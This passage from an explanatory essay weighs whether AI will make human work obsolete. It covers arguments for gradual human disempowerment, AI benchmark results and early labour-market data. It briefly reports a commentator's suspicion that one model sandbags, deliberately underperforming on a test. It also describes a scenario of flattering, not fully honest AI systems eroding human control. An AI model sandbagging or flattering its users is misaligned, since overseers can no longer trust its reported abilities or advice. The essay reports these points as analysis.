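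The telephone industry shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Inventors had automatic switching by the 1890s, but AT&T, which had a near-monopoly on American telephones, took about ninety years to stop using manual operators. Anyone who predicted in 1900 that operators would disappear would have seemed wrong for decades. But the operators did disappear, even though AT&T had no rivals pressing it to change faster. A new company built around AI has no old departments to reorganise, and older companies may have to copy it or close.

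Slow adoption could still keep wages growing in Korinek and Suh's model, but only if there is no limit to how difficult tasks can be. If there is a limit, slow adoption mostly postpones the end of that growth, which may have been enough for an operator who could work until retirement.

### Choosing what to build

Acemoglu does not think good jobs will appear on their own. He blames the industry's enthusiasm for replacing people on its business models, the dominance of a few large companies, an ideological attachment to AGI and a low opinion of human skills. He prefers tools that help workers, such as one that predicts which pupils will struggle with a lesson so that the teacher can prepare. He proposes encouraging such tools by taxing labour and capital at the same rate, subsidising demonstration projects, taxing digital advertising and creating a market in which experts can sell high-quality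 data.

Tadepalli (2026), in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI*, replies that nobody can tell from a tool alone whether it will help workers. A tool that takes over tasks can make a product so cheap that firms need more people to meet the demand, as with the surveyors whose customers ordered fifteen times as many reports. A tool that helps surveyors work faster can put most of them out of work if customers order few extra reports. Tadepalli has a point about employment, but a tool can still affect pay by making expertise more or less valuable, as happened with bookkeepers and inventory clerks. Equal tax rates on people and machines would also remove one reason for firms to prefer machines, whatever the tools were like.

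*The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects questions about AI that Acemoglu posted on Twitter in October 2026, along with the economist Joshua Gans's answer to each. Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are building "distorted intelligence", which performs impressively on what its makers measure but becomes more likely to malfunction as people demand more from it. He would confine AI to uses where it is safe. He also argues that if AI is going to transform jobs and much else, democratic institutions should decide its direction, because leaving that to experts would be hard to justify.

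Gans answers that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent. This matters for jobs as well as safety. If AI is as brittle as Acemoglu suspects, firms will need people to supervise it, but a very capable system that only occasionally goes wrong might still be cheaper than a human workforce. Gans also objects that walls around AI would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few large organisations. He would rather deal with problems as they arise, as societies already do with badly behaved people.

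That is a risky policy if some mistakes are irreversible. But Gans's point about experiments is awkward for Acemoglu, whose theory relies on new tasks to make up for the old ones. People often discover new tasks by trying a technology where nobody planned to use it, so strict limits on use would prevent some discoveries as well as some accidents.

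## The view that people who are not needed lose their influence

The fifth position, gradual disempowerment, is about power, so "obsolete" here means having no influence, whether over the economy, the state or culture.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people who are not needed lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control gradually, as companies, governments and individuals hand over one decision after another, each time because a machine could make it better or more cheaply. Most warnings about AI taking control instead describe a sudden event, in which a system outwits its makers or somebody uses it to seize power.

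### Six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call a social system "aligned" if it gives people roughly what they want, whether or not it is fair. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states are broadly aligned with people today, but nothing guarantees that they will stay so.
2. People keep them aligned partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because none of these systems can work without human labour and thought.
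3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Some incentives already reward harming people, and AI may follow them more effectively than people do.
5. Drift in one system makes the others worse. Companies can use money to change laws, for example, and the new laws can bring them more money.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

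Nearly all of the argument depends on the third claim, that people's influence weakens when AI replaces their work. The first two claims mostly describe the present, and few people would dispute them. The later claims explain how the drift would speed up, spread and end, so they matter much less if people keep their influence after losing their work.

The evidence that people lose influence when they are not needed is suggestive but thin. Pensioners have a great deal of political influence without doing paid work, but they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, many of whom are their children. Kulveit and colleagues point to governments that live on oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens, though even those governments need people to staff their ministries and police. No country has ever managed without the work of most of its people, which makes the claim hard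 to test. Kulveit and colleagues say this is also why we overlook how much being needed protects us.

### How people would lose their hold on the economy

Household spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and most income is still pay for work, so the economy is mostly people making things for other people. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas work for their own reasons, without any official having to order them to serve coffee drinkers, and because you earned the money by doing something useful for somebody else.

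People also steer the economy on purpose, by striking, boycotting companies and refusing to work in industries they dislike. If few good chemists will work for a tobacco company, it has to pay more or make do with worse ones. If the company could rent AI chemists, the human chemists' refusal would not affect it.

Competition would push firms to hand over decisions as well as tasks. Suppose two shipping companies use AI to choose routes and suppliers. At one, a manager checks every choice, which takes a day. At the other, the AI acts immediately and gets the cheapest berths. If the AI's choices are usually good, the first company will lose customers unless it drops the checks. AI also works all night, and firms don't have to pay a minimum wage or payroll tax for it.

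The pressure on firms to stop having people check machines' work is easy to overstate. While machines still make expensive mistakes, checking their work can give a firm an advantage, and firms that stop too early will lose money. The pressure becomes strong only when a person's approval does little except add delay.

People using AI would probably outcompete other workers before AI working alone did. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, considers the case where people using AI win because they are more efficient, but the AI shifts their work away from the values they would have expressed on their own. Economically and culturally important work could then drift from what people want even though a person was involved in all of it.

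People would also stop preparing for work that they expected machines to do, and this could happen even if they were wrong. If medical schools had followed Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, today's shortage would be worse, and hospitals would have more reason to let AI read scans unsupervised. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which expecting AI to do a job discourages investment in human skills, which makes AI more necessary.

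People who lose their wages also lose power as customers. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods and services, and people buy 70 of them. AI then raises production to 10,000, while people, who now live on benefits and a few shares, buy 700. They are ten times richer, but their share of all spending has fallen from 70% to 7%. Companies that once designed most things for them now earn far more by building data centres, power stations and machines for other companies. AI would also make many choices that people make now, such as whom to hire and which supplier to use.

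### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for an outcome in which people keep their wealth, or even grow richer, but lose their share of influence. It would be easy to miss because growth and living standards might both look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, since people could no longer direct most of the world's resources towards goals they had chosen.

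Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet even basic needs. For example, people might have ten times as much money as before, but if data centres and robot factories outbid them for land and energy, and food and housing become twenty times as expensive, they could afford only half as much of both. Companies might also stop maintaining supply chains that only people use. Entertainment could still be almost free, because it depends mostly on thinking, which would be cheap, and needs little land.

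Relative disempowerment seems much more likely than absolute disempowerment, which, as in Barnett's argument about wages, would require land or energy to become extremely scarce. There is little sign of that so far. An economy a hundred times larger could feed everybody with a tiny part of its output. People would go hungry only if whoever controlled that output refused to share it and nobody could force them to. So how bad things get depends largely on whether people still have influence over the state.

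### Why the state might not come to the rescue

Kulveit and colleagues argue that solving a problem in one system can create a worse one in another. Their example is the obvious remedy of having the state tax AI companies and give the money to everybody else.

Most governments today depend largely on taxes from people's work, so a government that impoverishes its workers loses revenue. Once AI does the work, the government gets its money from AI companies instead and passes some of it on to the people. They lose their economic influence over the government because it no longer needs them for revenue. They also rely on its payments for food and rent, which gives it power over them. It could, for instance, threaten to stop the payments of anyone who joined a protest.

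Redistribution would still help, because without it people would be poor as well as powerless. But the payments would continue only if something other than the need for tax revenue kept the government responsive.

In a response called *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson suggests that the state could give everybody some money, require them by law to invest it and let them spend only the returns. People would then have incomes of their own that didn't depend on a new decision by the state every year. Kulveit replied that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. This matters more when nobody can earn a wage, because people who lose their savings then have no way to rebuild them.

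Other remedies shift the burden in similar ways. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, officials gain power over what everybody reads. Giving voters more direct control of the state also gives more control to whoever can sway them. The links between business, politics and culture do not inherently favour the public. The tobacco industry, for example, used its profits for decades to influence both lawmakers and popular attitudes. All of this can happen without a plot, because AI companies already have reasons to resist regulation and countries already have reasons to race each other.

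Kulveit and colleagues treat the economy, culture and politics as roughly equal. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues instead that people's loss of influence starts with culture, because that is where they form the values they use to govern the other two.

Davidson asks why the three systems wouldn't support each other, given that they start out working reasonably well. A prosperous and well-informed public could vote for rules that kept it prosperous and well informed. The best answer is that the pressure to replace people acts on all three systems at once. But Kulveit and colleagues never estimate how strong that pressure is compared with people's determination to protect themselves, which weakens their argument.

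### Would honest AI advisers prevent it?

Several readers who commented on the paper's forum post doubted that people would let this happen if they had trustworthy AI to advise them. If engineers learn to build AI that reliably does what its owner wants, shareholders, ministers and voters could ask it where a proposed arrangement would lead. If the answer was that they would lose all control, self-interest alone would lead them to vote for something else.

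One commenter added that loyal AI could keep its owner competitive by investing and bargaining as aggressively as any rival's AI, and then let its owner decide how to use the proceeds. On this view, handing over work and even decisions to AI is harmless as long as people still get to spend the profits.

The paper's defenders answered that an AI's loyalty to one person does not determine what happens when groups compete. One of them described two teams of people and AI. One team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The other gives the same instruction but adds that its people must stay in charge. The defender expected the first team to win, but its people to be out of power by the end.

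The commenter asked why staying in charge should cost so much, and why both groups couldn't survive. Much of the disagreement is about whether control is a one-off or a permanent expense. Suppose a careful group and a reckless group start with equal wealth, and the reckless group's wealth grows by 10% a year. The careful group might spend a tenth of its wealth at the start on making its AI loyal, and then grow just as fast. Or it might have to keep checking its AI forever, and grow by only 8% a year.

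| Years | Careful group's share of total wealth, one-off cost | Careful group's share, permanent cost | Careful group's wealth compared with the start, permanent cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 50% | 1 |
| 50 | 47% | 29% | 47 times |
| 100 | 47% | 14% | 2,200 times |
| 200 | 47% | 2.5% | 4.8 million times |

A one-off cost of making software loyal would hardly affect the careful group's influence. If the cost is permanent, the group eventually has almost no influence, but this takes a very long time and the group becomes extremely rich in the meantime. This is the mildest form of relative disempowerment. A larger gap in growth, or a winner-takes-all contest, would be much more dangerous. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Engineers might have to repeat the work of making software loyal for every new and more capable model.

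Another reply is that companies and governments would have advisers too, and better ones. Somebody who sues a large company today can sometimes outthink its lawyers, because both sides rely on human brains. In future, a cheap personal AI assistant might face a system with vastly more computing power. Good advice also helps only people who listen to it. One commenter observed that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the world's best economists, who would have warned him against price controls in Venezuela.

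Kulveit also doubts that the people at the top of an organisation really control it. He expects companies and governments to make their AI loyal to the institution, whoever is nominally in charge. His example is the British tax authority, which still collects money in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how it is spent.

The English monarchy is a poor example of influence being lost unnoticed because, as a reader pointed out, Charles I was executed after defying Parliament and James II was deposed. The English landowners whom Kulveit and colleagues mention are a better example. They entered the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the entrepreneurs were people too, so even this example shows power moving from one group of people to another.

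### Everybody, or everybody except a few

Davidson bases his response on that distinction. He agrees that most people could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. If AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. He sees no reason why competition would lead to AI systems owning property, because an owner can tell an AI to make as much money as possible, leave it unsupervised, and still keep the money. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them.

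He also can't see how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies would fail to protect themselves if they had honest advisers. He guesses that all people losing power, even though engineers know how to make AI loyal, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI.

One commenter on his post replied that powerful people might knowingly accept a bad bargain. They would be rich and powerful for a hundred years, and in exchange their AI could then do as it pleased. Anyone who refused might lose out to those who accepted.

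Davidson then tried to build the best case against his own view. He imagined about twenty leading AI companies whose systems do not seek power but are not fully honest. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop offering the kind that gives unwelcome warnings. People come to believe that AI deserves a growing share of the world's resources, partly because this belief excuses what they are already doing. The few who disagree fall behind because they are less willing to use such systems. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but still thought changes on that scale were unlikely.

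His objection is a good one, but it offers little comfort to most people, because it only narrows the claim from "humanity loses its influence" to "nearly everybody loses their influence". The commenter who defended AI advisers likewise said that the typical person should not find his argument reassuring. Whether a few people keep power or nobody does matters more for choosing a remedy. If a few owners hold the power, the remedy is to spread ownership and limit how owners can use that power, but changing the owners won't help if nobody holds it.

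Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and loyal AI might give them more of what they want than they could get themselves. Kulveit and colleagues ask who could change course if AI stopped giving people what they want.

### What people might do about it

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of influence leads to another, but few in which a loss provokes people to fight back. In England, the Luddites smashed textile machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. AI may displace many skilled professionals, who are often better placed to organise. Jedlička expects two hostile camps to form: people who make their living from AI and people who have lost out because of it.

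He also doubts that places with such different institutions would end up with the same kind of disempowerment at the same time. The European Union has a long tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules.

The "social singularity" of his title is a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of very powerful AI, possibly before that AI exists. An expectation can make itself come true, as when customers wrongly believe a bank is about to fail and cause it to fail by all withdrawing their money. With AI, the expectation could instead prevent the outcome, because if enough people believed they were about to lose their influence, they might stop the development that would have taken it from them.

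Timing helps his case, because a strike hurts an employer most while the employer still needs the strikers. People who act on a warning therefore have more power than people who wait until it comes true. But his examples show that people resist new machines, not that they succeed. He concedes that machine-breaking often had only a brief effect, that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before anything interrupted them.

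Jedlička also underrates Kulveit and colleagues' answer about differences between countries. If some countries limit AI to preserve their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least influence. The careful countries would have to loosen their limits or fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that limits on AI will need international agreement and will mostly just delay the loss of influence.

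Differences between countries make it harder to believe that the loss of influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people lose their influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Kulveit and colleagues argue that there might be no way back because elections, strikes and protests would have stopped working. That is plausible for a single country after many years, but much harder to show for the whole world.

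Davidson thinks people can largely leave the problem until it appears, because a gradual process gives them time to study it with AI's help. This is reasonable only if they notice the problem while they can still act. Kulveit and colleagues want to track warning signs, such as how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money they spend without supervision. They also propose taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates to represent them. They admit nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, and that the more a safeguard costs, the harder companies will try to get around it.

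## How much human work AI can do now

All five positions depend on what machines can do. "Obsolete" here means that a machine can do a person's work and, where prices can be compared, do it for less. As of 2026, AI has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, but most of its attempts at ordinary freelance projects aren't good enough for a paying client.

### Games without instructions

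ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and how to win. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, first tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people could solve all of them. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI models scored under 1%.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
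|---|---|---|
| Best model, March 2026 | under 1% | – |
| GPT-5.6, July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's *Results* reports the July score and the perfect score, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the 70.3% in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 79%.

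The two setups differ in what a model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted setup, it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses conversations that grow too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level. With the adapted setup, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels.

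ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the standard conditions, which also make it easier to compare models fairly. But an employer would use whichever setup worked best, so the higher scores are the better guide to whether AI could replace workers.

GPT-6 Astra also learned quickly. In the adapted setup, it needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid human players roughly $18 for each game they attempted and completed, so the same money would have paid people to complete more than 1,000 games, far more than the test contains.

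ARC Prize does not consider Astra to be AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, which most jobs lack.

### A theorem and a low score

GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that did so badly on the standard games, had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. The conjecture is about networks of points joined by lines that stay connected if any single line is removed. It holds that every such network has a set of loops that together run along every line exactly twice. This is easy to understand, but mathematicians had been unable to prove it since the 1970s.

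We would expect a person who could do that to manage a puzzle game too. AI can have one ability without the other, so it is risky to infer from a famous proof that AI can do work in general. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls this the fallacy of composition, which means reasoning from a part to the whole. He has a point, but it also applies to AI's failures. The low game scores did not show that AI was bad at learning unfamiliar rules in general, and they were out of date within two months.

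### Work that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index is a more direct test, because every project in it is a job that somebody paid a freelancer to do. The index has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, design and data analysis, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which helped to create it, says the median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

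When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI system succeeded on six projects, or 2.5% of them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, give 16.1%.) Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, so the July score probably understates what AI can do now.

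One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's version was much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture, but its actual 3D model was a misshapen block.

Even where the AI succeeds, it may not save money yet. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time and succeeded on 15.8% of projects, each acceptable result would cost about $950, while the freelancers charged $600 on average. Someone would also have to check about six results to find each acceptable one. The $950 estimate is too high, because many projects used less than the limit and a sensible client would send the AI only the kinds of work it does well.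 If every project did cost $150, a 25% success rate would match the freelancers' average price, before the cost of checking.

Having AI check the work does not solve this yet. The Center built an AI judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human judges had passed 6.3%. To spot the fake bathroom, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around, and AI judges are weak at the same things as AI workers.

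Projects that took people longer were not harder for the AI. It could finish some digital art or coding in minutes when a person would need hours, but it could not reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving game. If a job includes even one such task, the employer still needs a person or another tool for that task.

### Why other tests give higher scores

Scores are much higher on GDPval, an OpenAI test that covers 44 occupations, from social workers to film editors. Professionals averaging 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, and experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In OpenAI's updated results, experts rated the best model's work at least as good as the professional's about 74% of the time.

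The gap between 74% and 15.8% is partly due to the different kinds of work tested. GDPval tasks mostly end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which AI produces easily, whereas many freelance projects need specialised software for 3D models, sound or video. In both tests, the AI also gets a clear brief and everything it needs, while real clients change their minds, forget to mention things and call partway through a project. Brand and Burnham (2026) therefore argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole digital professions.

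Newer GDPval results are less useful for comparing AI with human professionals. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* rates models against each other with a system like the one used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first at 1866, and models from Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot are nine or ten points behind, so Opus would beat them only about 51% of the time. The ratings show that several companies have caught up with each other, but not how often a model matches a professional. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

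AI has made the most progress in software, where the newest test sets a high standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, measures whether a software project's maintainers would accept an AI's changes. They may refuse a change that works, because they would have to maintain the code for years. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison.

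### Work that is hard to check

These results fit the popular explanation that AI is best at work that is easy to check. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, so developers can let a model attempt millions of such problems and reward each success. Nobody can grade a business strategy or a floor plan that way. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, likewise expected the model to do best where answers can be verified and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks.

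The clearest evidence for this comes from research on AI safety. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a study in which models read 92 pairs of research proposals and picked the better of each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two did about as well as chance and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse.

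With 92 pairs, 60% is about 55 right answers, and guessing would give about 46, so even the best model did only slightly better than chance. Newer models did no better than older ones. The human score is not very high either, which suggests that some of the pairs were close. Still, choosing what to work on is a large part of senior people's work, and models that can prove theorems seem to be poor at it. Mowshowitz describes the same imbalance in GPT-6.2 Astra, which can solve extremely hard problems but often fails to work out what the user wanted. He also suspects it of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can, so its low score may not be due entirely to a lack of ability.

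Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. AI still struggles to transcribe tunes, even though the transcriptions are fairly easy to check. Many of the failed freelance projects went wrong because the AI could not use the software properly, a skill that developers can test and train. Success on the freelance projects rose sixfold in less than a year, even though people had to judge the results. The gap could close quickly if the main obstacle is skill with software, but the *TASTE* results give little sign of that happening if the obstacle is judgement.

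### Twenty economists

Economic analysis is somewhere in the middle, because a machine can check the numbers but not whether the advice is wise. In October 2026 the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, said that if he had the job today and had to choose between 20 staff and current AI, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". Irwin (2026) reported the remark in *AI economic research is getting really good*, an article about Furman's new website, which tracks economic data and rates how keen each Federal Reserve official is to raise interest rates. Furman built the site in his spare time, mostly with Claude. Irwin thought it would once have taken thousands of hours and a seven-figure budget.

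After many former colleagues objected, Furman (2026) went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He now thinks that about ten people with AI could do most of what the 35 staff at the Council of Economic Advisers did. He says AI could do 95% of his own work as a junior economist there in the 1990s, when he wrote memos, tracked data and helped with speeches. The rest was errands, such as fetching the chairman a new tie. But Furman does not think AI could have replaced him when he was chairman himself, because that job was mostly meetings, speeches and testifying to Congress. He says this has nothing to do with who is cleverer. Junior staff at the neighbouring National Economic Council spend their days running meetings and building coalitions, so their jobs may be safer than those of senior economists at his own council.

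This is an expert's judgement about his own field, and nobody has tried running the council that way. The closest thing to a trial comes from Casey Mulligan, who built AI tools at two federal offices and wrote that the offices ended up needing more economists, because faster research made people ask for more of it. *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026) includes his reply and several others. Mulligan and Furman could both be right, because Furman is asking how few people could reproduce the old output, while Mulligan is describing what happened to demand when research became faster, as with the surveyors whose customers ordered more reports.

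Claudia Sahm, who worked for Furman at the council, thinks he has mistaken the council's tasks for its purpose, which is largely to stop bad ideas. *“用AI换掉20个经济学家”引论战* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises her argument. Staff economists are often on loan from universities or the Federal Reserve, so they have less to lose by telling a president no. The Nobel laureate Kenneth Arrow used to say that the most valuable thing he ever did was write a memo as a council economist in the 1960s, opposing a plan to widen the Panama Canal with atomic bombs. Sahm says AI models tend not to point out bad ideas.

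That may be true of current models, but developers could presumably train a model to object more. Sahm's other example is harder to rebut. Seven years into a recovery, the president wanted to know why nearly half of Americans still could not cover a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something. The team searched every dataset it could find and wrote several memos. Sahm thinks AI would have sped this up without producing a better answer, because nobody had one. AI has since solved previously unsolved problems in mathematics, but everyone could agree on what a right answer to those would look like.

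### Physical work

None of these tests covers physical work, so a model could get full marks on all of them and still be unable to change a nappy or fix a boiler. Jones and Tonetti estimate that office work makes up about a third of the American economy, so most of the economy would still depend on other kinds of work. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) listed reasoning about physical space among the things that leading AI systems still had difficulty with.

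Factories have used robots for decades and installed 542,000 of them in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most repeat a few programmed movements. General-purpose robots have done much less outside demonstrations. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoid robots had helped make more than 30,000 cars at a BMW plant. The robots did only one task, picking up metal parts and placing them for welding, in a building designed for machines.

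Homes are harder for robots because every one is different. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 household robot. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, an employee can control it remotely. A person is then still doing the work, but from somewhere else, perhaps a country with lower wages. Robots have probably improved since then, as AI models have.

NEO's price suggests that cost is no longer the main problem. If wear and a normal profit come to 10% of the price each year, as in the earlier example of a $1 million robot, NEO would cost its owner $2,000 a year. That is far less than a cleaner earns in any rich country, so the robot would already be worth buying if it could do a cleaner's job.

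Reliability is harder to achieve than a low price. If a plumbing repair takes 200 actions and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it would complete only about 13% of repairs without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy per action, it would complete about 82% without one. A robot can notice and correct some mistakes, but others cause serious damage, such as a flood. Software agents make mistakes too, but they can usually try again with little harm done.

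### 2030 or 2040

In November 2026, Dwarkesh Patel said he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought very powerful AI was at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics.

Patel's forecast assumes that AI research is enough like mathematics for the same thing to happen there. The two are alike in that researchers can often measure whether a change makes a model better, so AI can try thousands of changes and keep the ones that work. But somebody has to decide which ideas deserve an expensive experiment, and *TASTE* suggests that models are bad at this. Patel would still be right if trying a huge number of ideas worked about as well as choosing good ones.

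Ege Erdil, one of the Mechanize researchers who welcomed full automation in *Life after work*, expects it to take longer. In a debate on Patel's podcast later that month, he gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself so quickly that it surpassed every human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040. For this estimate to be right, something has to hold AI back for another decade or so, such as the limits of robots or the difficulty of checking some kinds of work.

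The two forecasts are closer than their dates suggest because they are about different things. AI could match every expert by 2030, and people could still be needed to repair roofs until 2040. On either forecast, AI would threaten office workers' jobs well before roofers' jobs. Neither forecast covers when firms would switch to AI, which could be much later.

### Results that would change the picture

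An AI proof of another famous theorem would be weak evidence that full substitution is near, because AI can already prove famous theorems. A rise in the Remote Labor Index to 80% or 90% would be much stronger evidence, provided people still judged the work and the AI cost less than the freelancers. Success on a test with a vague brief and a client who keeps changing it would be stronger still, as would a government office that ran for a few years with ten people instead of 35 and gave advice that outsiders thought was just as good. For physical work, good evidence would be a robot that could enter an unfamiliar house and repair the boiler without human control, for less than a plumber charges.

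Full substitution would look further off if AI's scores on freelance projects levelled off at, say, 40% while it went on solving harder and harder mathematics, or if several more generations of models did no better than chance at picking good research proposals. It would also look further off if robot companies had to hire remote operators almost as fast as they sold robots, because that would mean the robots were still a long way from doing the work themselves.

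## What has happened to jobs and wages so far

So far, AI has made few Americans obsolete in the sense of being unprofitable to employ. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0% in November 2026, lower than a year earlier. But firms have hired fewer young people for work that AI does well, and workers' share of national income is the lowest on record. Economists disagree about how much of either change is due to AI.

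### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll provider ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. It was first published in August 2025 and was updated a year later with data up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups, ranked by AI exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

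Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it rose by about 10%. Relative to November 2022 levels, young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is now 19% lower than in the rest, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%.

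This gap arose because firms hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Young workers already in those jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, as did other workers. The drop in employment is concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, judging by what users ask Anthropic's Claude to do. Employment held steady or grew in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

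Pay has hardly changed. Young people's starting pay shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI, though we might expect starting salaries to fall if AI were already a cheap replacement for a junior programmer. Firms may be slow to cut pay. The data also leave out bonuses, overtime and company shares, which matter most in some of the highly exposed jobs.

### Interest rates, remote work and degrees

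American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and firms often hire less when borrowing is expensive. Remote work may also have reduced the hiring of beginners by making them less attractive to employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues test such explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in these respects. This table shows how young workers' employment changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth.

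| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. The jobs most affected by rising rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity to interest rates dates from before 2020 and mainly captures goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office jobs.

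Education is much harder to rule out. Adjusting for it halves the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap could be due to chance. The pandemic may have disrupted the studies of people who were about to start graduate jobs. But AI is also good at the sort of knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may remove part of AI's own effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations.

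The timing is also unclear, because *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) dates the start of the decline to before the technology that is supposed to have caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept part of this. Exposed jobs boomed early in the pandemic, gaining about 13 points on the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and have lost about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the boom, but the other 17 are harder to dismiss because the decline continued for more than three years after exposed jobs had returned to their old position.

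More importantly, the gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. Both sources show a gap in the same direction, so something is probably happening to young workers, but 19% may well be too high for the United States as a whole.

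### Studies that find little effect

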